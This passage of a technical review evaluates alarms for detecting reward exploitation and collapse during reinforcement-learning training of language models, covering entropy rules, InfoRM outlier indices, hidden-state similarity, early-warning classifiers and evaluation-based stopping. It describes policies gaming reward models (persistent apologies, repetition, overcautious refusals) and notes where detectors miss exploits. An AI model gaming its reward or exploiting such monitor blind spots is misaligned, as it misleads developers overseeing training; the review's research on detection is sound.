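| Supervised training on the next observation (8 billion) | fell to 0.03 | 0% |
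| Prediction reward, standard GRPO, slowly reduced to zero (4 billion) | back at 0.44 after the collapse | 0% |

In the third and fourth runs, the agents earned no reward for predictions but received extra supervised training on correct descriptions of the next observation. The 4-billion-parameter agent reached its lowest entropy just before its success rate rose from 28% to 59% in about seven steps. An alarm set at an entropy of 0.05 would have stopped that run, one of the best in the study. The 8-billion-parameter agent reached almost the same entropy and never recovered.

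Wang gives a different reason for each of the first three dips in entropy. The first agent was becoming more confident as it succeeded more often. The second became more predictable early in training while its predictions were getting worse, and the third was consolidating before its breakthrough. Park and colleagues showed that clipping can also lower entropy, whatever the reward. Low entropy therefore has too many possible causes to serve as an alarm by itself.

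### The combined rule

Wang's alarm requires three things to have happened during a run, though not necessarily at the same time:

1. Token entropy has declined.
2. Prediction accuracy has reached at least 0.95.
3. The average episode has lasted at least 95% of the limit, or 47.5 of 50 steps.

The second and third conditions describe an agent that can predict what it will see next but isn't finishing its tasks. Wang chose the thresholds using four collapsed runs, froze them, and applied the rule once to 14 other runs. Three of those had collapsed, and the rule detected them 73, 53 and 13 steps before success fell to 6.5% or less and stayed there. A run of 150 steps took 18 to 24 hours, so even the shortest warning left at least an hour and a half to intervene. But success starts to decline well before it settles that low, so the 13-step warning may have come after the decline had begun.

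The other 11 runs did not collapse, and the rule raised an alarm in one of them. The agent in that run earned its extra reward by reporting confidence in itself. Its success rate during training was 49.5%, the same as in the run with no extra reward. In a later test on 140 games, it scored 38.6%, while three ordinary runs averaged 44.1%. That difference is within the margin of error, so the alarm may have been false, or it may have correctly flagged a mildly damaged agent.

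Detecting all three collapses is encouraging but weak evidence. A rule that detects only 37% of collapses would still detect three in a row about 5% of the time, and a rule with a 36% false-alarm rate would raise no more than one alarm in 11 healthy runs about 5% of the time. Some of the healthy runs were also easy cases. Three had no extra reward or supervised training, so they were unlikely to meet the second condition, and two were the runs whose entropy dips led Wang to combine several conditions.

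Five more runs collapsed after the test date, and Wang never scored them. Two of these used WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In the easier version, success never rose above 9.4%, so there was no healthy period in which to give a warning. The rule also could not have detected the 8-billion-parameter collapse in the table, because that agent's responses shrank from 179 tokens per step to 36 and its episodes did not run to the limit. Wang treats such collapses as outside the rule's scope.

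It is unclear how much entropy contributes to the rule. Entropy declined in both healthy and collapsing runs, so the rule probably relied mostly on the other two conditions to tell them apart. The length condition is also close to a direct measure of failure, because an agent that finishes a task stops early. If successful episodes average 30 steps, an overall average of 47.5 steps means that at most 12.5% of episodes succeed. Wang doesn't report a comparison with a simple alarm for a falling success rate, which would show whether the combined rule is any better.

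### Rolling back when entropy falls and reward stalls

Another way to reduce false alarms is to combine entropy with the task score. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to answer questions about images by searching the web, using up to 75 rounds of tool calls. Another language model scored each final answer from 0 to 1. They expected entropy to fall as the agent learned, so they looked for a fall in entropy with no improvement in the score. With H for average token entropy and a for the average score, both over a window of w updates ending at update u, their rule is

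H(u − w) − H(u) ≥ δ_H and |a(u) − a(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

where δ_H and δ_a are thresholds. If both conditions hold for several checks in a row, the developer returns to a checkpoint from before the fall. Training then resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁶. The score excludes the bonuses and penalties that Tai and colleagues added for behavior such as repeated searches, so changes in those cannot hide a plateau.

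They report using this procedure once, going back to step 20 and training to step 25. Entropy eventually recovered, and the resumed run scored higher on validation questions than the original continuation. The final validation score of 42.3% came from a test that allowed 75 rounds of tool calls, while the score on the same benchmark with 50 rounds was 35.7%, so part of the apparent gain may have come from the longer search. The restart also changed both the entropy bonus and the learning rate. Without a second restart that changed neither, we can't tell whether the bonus helped or the original run was unlucky.

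Wang's runs suggest two weaknesses in the rule. It requires the score to stay nearly constant, so a steep fall in success would not trigger it. And if the score is flat for a while before a breakthrough, as it may have been in the run whose entropy reached 0.04, the rule could discard the progress leading up to it. Rollback still looks promising for collapses like Wang's, because every failed rescue attempt in those runs started from a policy that was already declining or had collapsed.

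A stopping rule that uses entropy alone can end a run that is still improving. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a mathematics run that such a rule stopped early. When Verma resumed it, its score on held-out problems rose from 0.508 to 0.653, the highest of five runs. Verma now recommends switching to stopping rules that use held-out scores once a training method has proved stable. If entropy is below its limit but the held-out score is still rising and rewards still differ within groups, Verma takes the fall in entropy as a sign that the policy is improving.

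### Collapse from too little reward

Entropy can also collapse when the agent has found nothing to exploit. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real software bugs, with a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. The model almost never succeeded. In 30 steps its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens.

Verma attributes the fall in entropy to the rarity of successes and to clipping that did nothing to counter it. Rarity alone can't explain the fall, because a group in which every attempt scores 0 produces no update in the reward term. The few groups with a success must have determined the direction of training, but they contained too few examples to teach the model how to fix bugs. The reward climbed at first and then collapsed. A run that was exploiting its reward could show the same fall in entropy, but its reward would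 stay high.

Verma then changed the training method in stages and added partial rewards for activity such as running commands. The last version remained stable for 146 steps. Entropy fell gradually from 0.51 to 0.30, but the average reward stayed near 0.18 and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. An entropy alarm would not have detected that the agent was learning nothing.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) studies a model that was not an agent and gives a formula for how the signal disappears. The expected variance of pass-or-fail rewards in a group of g attempts is p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g, where p is the success rate. One model had made 5.8 passes through its demonstration data before reward training. Between steps 50 and 200, its success rate fell from 8.5% to 2%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in ten attempts fell from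 53% to 18%. For groups of eight, the formula gives a fall in variance from 0.068 to 0.017. If all problems were equally hard, the share of groups with no success would rise from 49% to 85%, leaving less to learn from. Token entropy fell from 0.013 to 0.005 nats over the same period. The study recommends monitoring entropy early in reward training, but even 0.013 nats is below the lowest reading in Wang's table, so a threshold from one setup may be useless in another.

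### Varied reasoning that ignores the situation

Weak reward signals can also damage an agent while its entropy stays high. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, trained agents on puzzles, navigation and other tasks, and found that their reasoning often stopped depending on the situation. They call this template collapse. With X for the situation and Z for the reasoning, the total entropy of the reasoning has two parts:

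H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Ordinary entropy monitoring tracks H(Z | X), the entropy of the reasoning Z within one situation X. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about the situation. Suppose two situations are equally common. A healthy agent has two equally likely lines of reasoning for each, all four different, so both quantities are 0.69 nats. A collapsed agent picks at random from the same four lines in either situation, so its mutual information is zero and its entropy within a situation is 1.39 nats. The collapsed agent would therefore look more diverse under entropy monitoring.

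To estimate mutual information, the researchers checked which situation in the batch made each piece of reasoning most probable under the policy. If the reasoning has become generic, this check identifies the right situation only at the chance rate, which is 1.6% with 64 situations. In their runs, this measure fell well before task success did, while entropy within situations remained high. Across runs, the best version of the measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, which is modest for a stopping rule, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

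Wang, Gui and colleagues attribute the problem to situations in which all attempts earn similar rewards. The task reward then contributes little to the update, while the KL penalty and entropy bonus keep changing the model in ways that don't depend on the situation. Concentrating each update on situations with more varied rewards raised peak success on a box-pushing puzzle from 12.9% to 28.9%.

### Surges of entropy

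Some agents fail as their entropy rises. In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Llama agents on ALFWorld and WebShop and found that entropy often moved in cycles. It first fell as the agents learned the required format for actions, then surged, subsided and surged again. During the surges, reward stalled or dropped. The agents also repeated more sentences within a response and more often chose product features that did not appear on the page. A repetition count would therefore have indicated less diversity during a surge, while token entropy would have indicated more.

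The researchers attribute the surges to similar hidden states in successful and failed attempts. An update that makes a failed attempt less likely also lowers the probability of similar successful ones, and the lost probability spreads over previously rare outputs. Razin and colleagues found a related effect in preference optimization. As an agent's attempts become more varied, an update on one affects the others less, and entropy falls until the attempts become similar again.

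The damage can outlast the surge in entropy. A response that repeats sentences but still completes the task earns the reward, so training reinforces the repetition along with the solution. A return to normal entropy is therefore poor evidence of recovery, as it was for Wang's collapsed agents. In the worst case, a Llama agent with 1 billion parameters fell to zero reward on WebShop after a surge. Training the model to represent successful and failed attempts differently raised its final success rate from 0% to 80%.

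Most runs ended much better than that one. Li, Im and Li saw surges across models and tasks, but agents trained without the remedy finished with average success rates of 81% to 92% on ALFWorld. A developer who stopped every run at its first surge would probably have abandoned many useful agents.

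## Alarms that use reward-model features, hidden states and outside judges

Entropy is a poor alarm because healthy training changes it too. Other alarms target exploitation more directly. Some use a model's internal features to check whether the policy's outputs have become unlike anything the reference model writes, and others use scores from an outside judge.

### Compressing the reward model's features

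To try to stop a reward model from rewarding incidental features such as length, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, used an information bottleneck, which limits how much a model can retain about its input. Their reward model has two parts. An encoder turns the prompt and response into a short list of numbers (128 in the best setting), and a small network computes the reward from that list alone. For each number, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation, then draws the number from that normal distribution. Training maximizes

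log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − c × (KL for chosen + KL for rejected)

The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry term. Each KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal distribution, which would be the same for every text and so carry no information. The weight c sets the strength of the compression. For a single number with mean m and standard deviation s, the KL divergence is

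½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²)

A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 incur a penalty of 2.32 nats, or 0.23 points of the objective at c = 0.1. The encoder should keep that number informative only if doing so improves the preference predictions by more than 0.23 points. The penalty should therefore remove quirks that help on only a few pairs, but length could still be encoded if annotators usually prefer longer answers.

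Miao and colleagues repeated the gold-judge experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Gold reward fell late in training under a standard reward model, especially after they had flipped a quarter of the labels, but kept rising under InfoRM. With real preference data, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's answer on 54.5% of helpfulness prompts and the standard policy's on 12.0%.

### From clusters to outliers

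The compressed features also provide an alarm. When GPT-4 labeled a response as overoptimized, the response usually lay far from the reference model's responses in feature space. Miao and colleagues turned this into a Cluster Separation Index:

1. Run the policy's and the reference model's responses to a set of test prompts through the encoder.
2. Group the policy's responses into clusters and find the center of each.
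3. Measure the distance d from each center to the nearest reference response.
4. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, n, and add up the results.

If 100 responses form one cluster at a distance of 0.1, the index is 10. If ten of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 5, the index rises to 59. In one run with a standard reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

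Their stopping rule ends training when the index changes by more than ten times the average of its earlier changes. If those averaged 2 points, a change of more than 20 would end the run. The rule suits sudden jumps but would miss a steady drift. If the index rose 5 points at every check, each change would equal the average of the earlier ones, and the rule would never end the run. Miao and colleagues concede that the index reacts with some delay and requires generating extra responses to test prompts.

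Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the clusters with a statistical test on each response. With μ and Σ for the mean and covariance of the reference responses' features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a response with features s is

D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

This distance gives a deviation more weight if the reference responses vary little in that direction. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response 1 unit from the mean on only the first feature has a D² of 1, while a response 1 unit from the mean on only the second has a D² of 100. If the reference features follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution. With two features, only 1% of reference responses have a D² above 9.2, so only the second response is an outlier. The alarm tracks the share of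 the policy's responses that are outliers at the 1% level.

Miao and colleagues first discard the most extreme reference responses so that the normal distribution fits better. This narrows the range that counts as ordinary, so the alarm probably flags more than 1% of ordinary responses. A rise from the starting rate is therefore a better warning sign than a rate above 1%.

### Detection tests and early stopping

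They tested the measure on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 sets of prompts. GPT-4 labeled a response as exploiting if it severely repeated itself, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. One such response answered a question about soil for cacti, wished the user luck, and then began explaining how to move a succulent outdoors. Exploiting responses consistently had larger Mahalanobis distances than normal ones. Euclidean distance and cosine distance separated the two groups much less well.

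This evidence is broad, but GPT-4 checked for only three familiar faults, so the tests do not show whether an unfamiliar exploit would stand out. Miao and colleagues plot the separation but give no false-alarm rate. In training with a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first, then rose sharply. GPT-4's ratings of the policy also fell late in training, but the study does not measure which change came first.

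To test early stopping, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B with a standard reward model and used the outlier share to decide when to stop. On two sets of prompts, the resulting policy had a higher win rate than both a policy trained without early stopping and one trained with a KL penalty. The researchers give the win rates only in a chart. They also do not state the outlier share at which they stopped, so another developer could not copy the rule directly.

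The measure also helped them choose settings. The outlier share rose late in training when c was below 0.1 but stayed low when c was 0.1 or above, and GPT-4's ratings were best at 0.1.

This alarm works only with InfoRM's compressed features, because many outliers in a standard reward model's feature space were normal responses. A developer can still train against a standard reward model and keep an InfoRM model just for monitoring, as Miao and colleagues did, but this means training a second reward model.

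They also subtracted the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during training, in place of a KL penalty. With InfoRM as the reward model and Llama-2-7B as the policy, training with the new penalty won 57% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost 13%. But using the distance as a penalty makes the alarm somewhat less useful, because training then favors any exploit that stays close to the reference responses, and the outlier share would not reveal it.

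### How outliers differ from low diversity

A diversity measure compares the policy's outputs with one another, while an outlier measure compares them with the reference model's outputs. Suppose the reference outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on some feature. A policy whose outputs all score 0.5 has no diversity on that feature and no outliers. Another policy, whose outputs are spread evenly between 5 and 15, has a standard deviation almost three times the reference model's, and all of its outputs are outliers.

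An outlier alarm might therefore have flagged the failing summarization policies whose entropy rose, without flagging the healthy policy that wrote nearly the same summary of a post 16 times.

The test could easily miss the wedding parties, though, because it scores one output at a time. If the reference model sometimes ends a story with a wedding, no single story that does so is unusual, even when every story does. Comparing averages would help. If every output shifts by one standard deviation on a feature, only about 6% become outliers on it, but the average of 100 outputs moves by ten standard errors.

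Outliers can also be improvements, because a policy that learns to do something the reference model never could will produce unusual outputs. In the tests above, normal responses stayed close to the reference model's, but those policies were learning ordinary chat.

### The reward for apologies

An alarm can also use the policy's hidden states. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Optimizing for those scores made the policy apologize persistently, and training collapsed.

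To see whether hidden states reveal exploitation, they took 100 prompts and sorted responses from training by hand, with eight exploiting and eight normal responses per prompt. They averaged each response's final hidden states over its tokens and compared the averages by cosine similarity:

| Pairs of responses | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Both exploiting | 0.67 |
| Both normal | 0.75 |
| One of each | 0.45 |

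The exploiting responses were slightly less alike than the normal ones, which is a problem for an alarm that looks for lost diversity. By these figures, 16 responses would have an average similarity of 0.75 if all were normal, 0.57 if half were exploiting and 0.67 if all were exploiting. As the exploit spread, measured diversity would rise and then fall only part of the way back to its original level.

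The low similarity between the two groups is more useful, because a developer who has found some exploiting responses could look for others with similar hidden states. This method requires labeled examples, whereas detecting the shared hidden-state shift that precedes one-word collapse in preference optimization does not. The two groups may also overlap considerably despite their low average similarity, and Huang and colleagues report no threshold or false-alarm rate. Since the hidden states for the same response changed markedly during training, the developer should compute all of them with one fixed checkpoint. Ordinary text embeddings might separate apologies from real answers just as well.

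Huang and colleagues used the hidden states to update the reward model throughout training rather than to raise an alarm. With Llama-3-8B, this raised the win rate on a chat benchmark from 30.2% to 38.2%. The win rate was 26.4% when they replaced the hidden states with random noise, so the states carried useful information. However, each update trains the reward model to prefer the response it scored highest to the one it scored lowest. If it wrongly scores an apology highest, the update could strengthen that mistake.

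### An early-warning model and its false alarms

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tried to predict exploitation one checkpoint ahead in small, GPT-2-sized policies. Abahana used 1,920 transitions, each comparing a policy's responses to the same prompt at two successive checkpoints. A transition counted as exploitation if the reward model's score rose while Claude's 1-to-10 helpfulness rating fell. This happened in 14.5% of transitions under PPO with no KL penalty and in none under DPO.

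Many of these cases may be noise. In the PPO runs without a penalty, both scores changed in 120 transitions. Claude's rating fell in 59% of those where the reward model's score rose and in 47% of those where the reward model's score fell, a difference that could easily be chance. Abahana reports that exploitation recurred on 38 of the 64 prompts, about as many as would have had at least two cases if the 127 cases had landed on prompts at random. That count therefore doesn't support Abahana's conclusion that exploitation is localized to particular prompts.

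The early-warning model is a logistic regression that uses only measurements from the earlier checkpoint, including the reward, both judges' scores, the KL divergence, response length, diversity and repetition. Its area under the curve was 0.821, which is the probability that it ranks a random case of exploitation above a random other case. Its precision was 0.167 and its recall was 0.789, with exploitation in 6.6% of the test transitions. The 576 test transitions must therefore have divided roughly like this:

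| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| No exploitation | 150 | 388 | 538 |

The model flags about 28% of the 538 cases without exploitation, and five out of six of its alarms are false. Not all of those 538 cases are healthy, since they include transitions where both scores fell. A random forest had a similar area under the curve (0.813) and raised only about 13 false alarms, but it caught just 4 of the 38 cases of exploitation.

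Combining alarms across prompts would help only modestly. At a checkpoint with 64 prompts, the logistic model would flag about 18 if none showed exploitation and about 23 if 14.5% did. Chance alone would move the count by about 4 in either direction, which is nearly as large as the difference between the two cases.

Even these figures may be optimistic. Abahana split the transitions at random, so the same prompts and training runs appear in both the training and test data. Regression to the mean may also help the model, because an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one regardless of training.

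The result also does not show whether diversity helped the prediction. The model's coefficients could not show this either, because diversity changes with length and KL divergence and can differ between training methods. For example, if the runs without a KL penalty had both more varied wording and more exploitation, diversity would predict exploitation without causing it.

### Stopping when evaluation scores fall

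A developer who can run an outside evaluation at every checkpoint can use the scores directly to decide when to stop training. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a run when its evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. They designed the rule for cloud platforms where many customers' training jobs share processors.

The runs were simulated, and no language models were trained. In the simulator, 60% of the RLHF runs reach their best score between 55% and 75% of the way through and then decline. The rest keep improving, with some noise. The main test compared three stopping rules:

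| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| A fixed point, 50% or 65% of the way through | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The false-positive rates are probably lower than they would be for RLHF runs alone. The fixed-point rule stops every RLHF run, including healthy ones, so its 64.5% false-positive rate appears to be a share of all jobs without exploitation, including other kinds of fine-tuning. If so, EvalStop ended about 2.3% of healthy RLHF runs, and the loss rule ended 38%. The loss rule's recall was also 38%, so it did no better than stopping runs at random. This was almost inevitable because the simulator gives healthy and exploiting runs similar loss curves.

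EvalStop's success also depends on the simulator, in which healthy runs never level off. Real ones often do, and then noise alone can make the score fall twice in a row. If the score is level and the noise is independent, the chance of this is about 17% over three evaluations and 29% over four. Stopping on a plateau usually sacrifices little progress, but it could sacrifice a lot before a breakthrough like the one in Wang's agent run. When Zhang and colleagues varied the noise, precision stayed above 90% at moderate levels.

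The rule can respond only after quality has fallen. By default, it evaluates a run after every 15% of training. If quality peaks at 60%, the score falls at 75% and again at 90%, so the rule stops the run at 90%. The default interval saved 9.9% of the planned computation. Evaluating every 5% saved 24%, and evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%.

The simulated scores measure quality by construction, but real judges can disagree about quality. In Abahana's PPO runs without a KL penalty, the two outside judges' scores moved in opposite directions in 9.4% of transitions.

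### Cost, lead time and false alarms

| Alarm | Main cost | Need for a judge | Lead time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier share (Miao and colleagues) | a second reward model and responses to test prompts | only to validate the alarm | not measured | not reported |
| Hidden-state similarity (Huang and colleagues) | labeled examples of the exploit | people to label examples | not measured | not reported |
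| Early-warning model (Abahana) | two judges' scores at every checkpoint | yes, before and during use | one checkpoint | 28% of cases without exploitation |
| Two falls in evaluation score (Zhang and colleagues) | repeated evaluations | yes, throughout | none | 1.5% of simulated jobs without exploitation |

The last two rows are hard to compare, because one counts single responses from small real models and the other counts whole simulated runs. Abahana's model also requires a lot of judging for what it provides, since a developer who has two judges' scores at every checkpoint could just watch those scores.

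The outlier share looks most promising as a first check. It needs no judge during training, so a developer could compute it often and run outside evaluations only when it rises. It still needs the kind of test that Wang ran on the combined entropy rule for agents.
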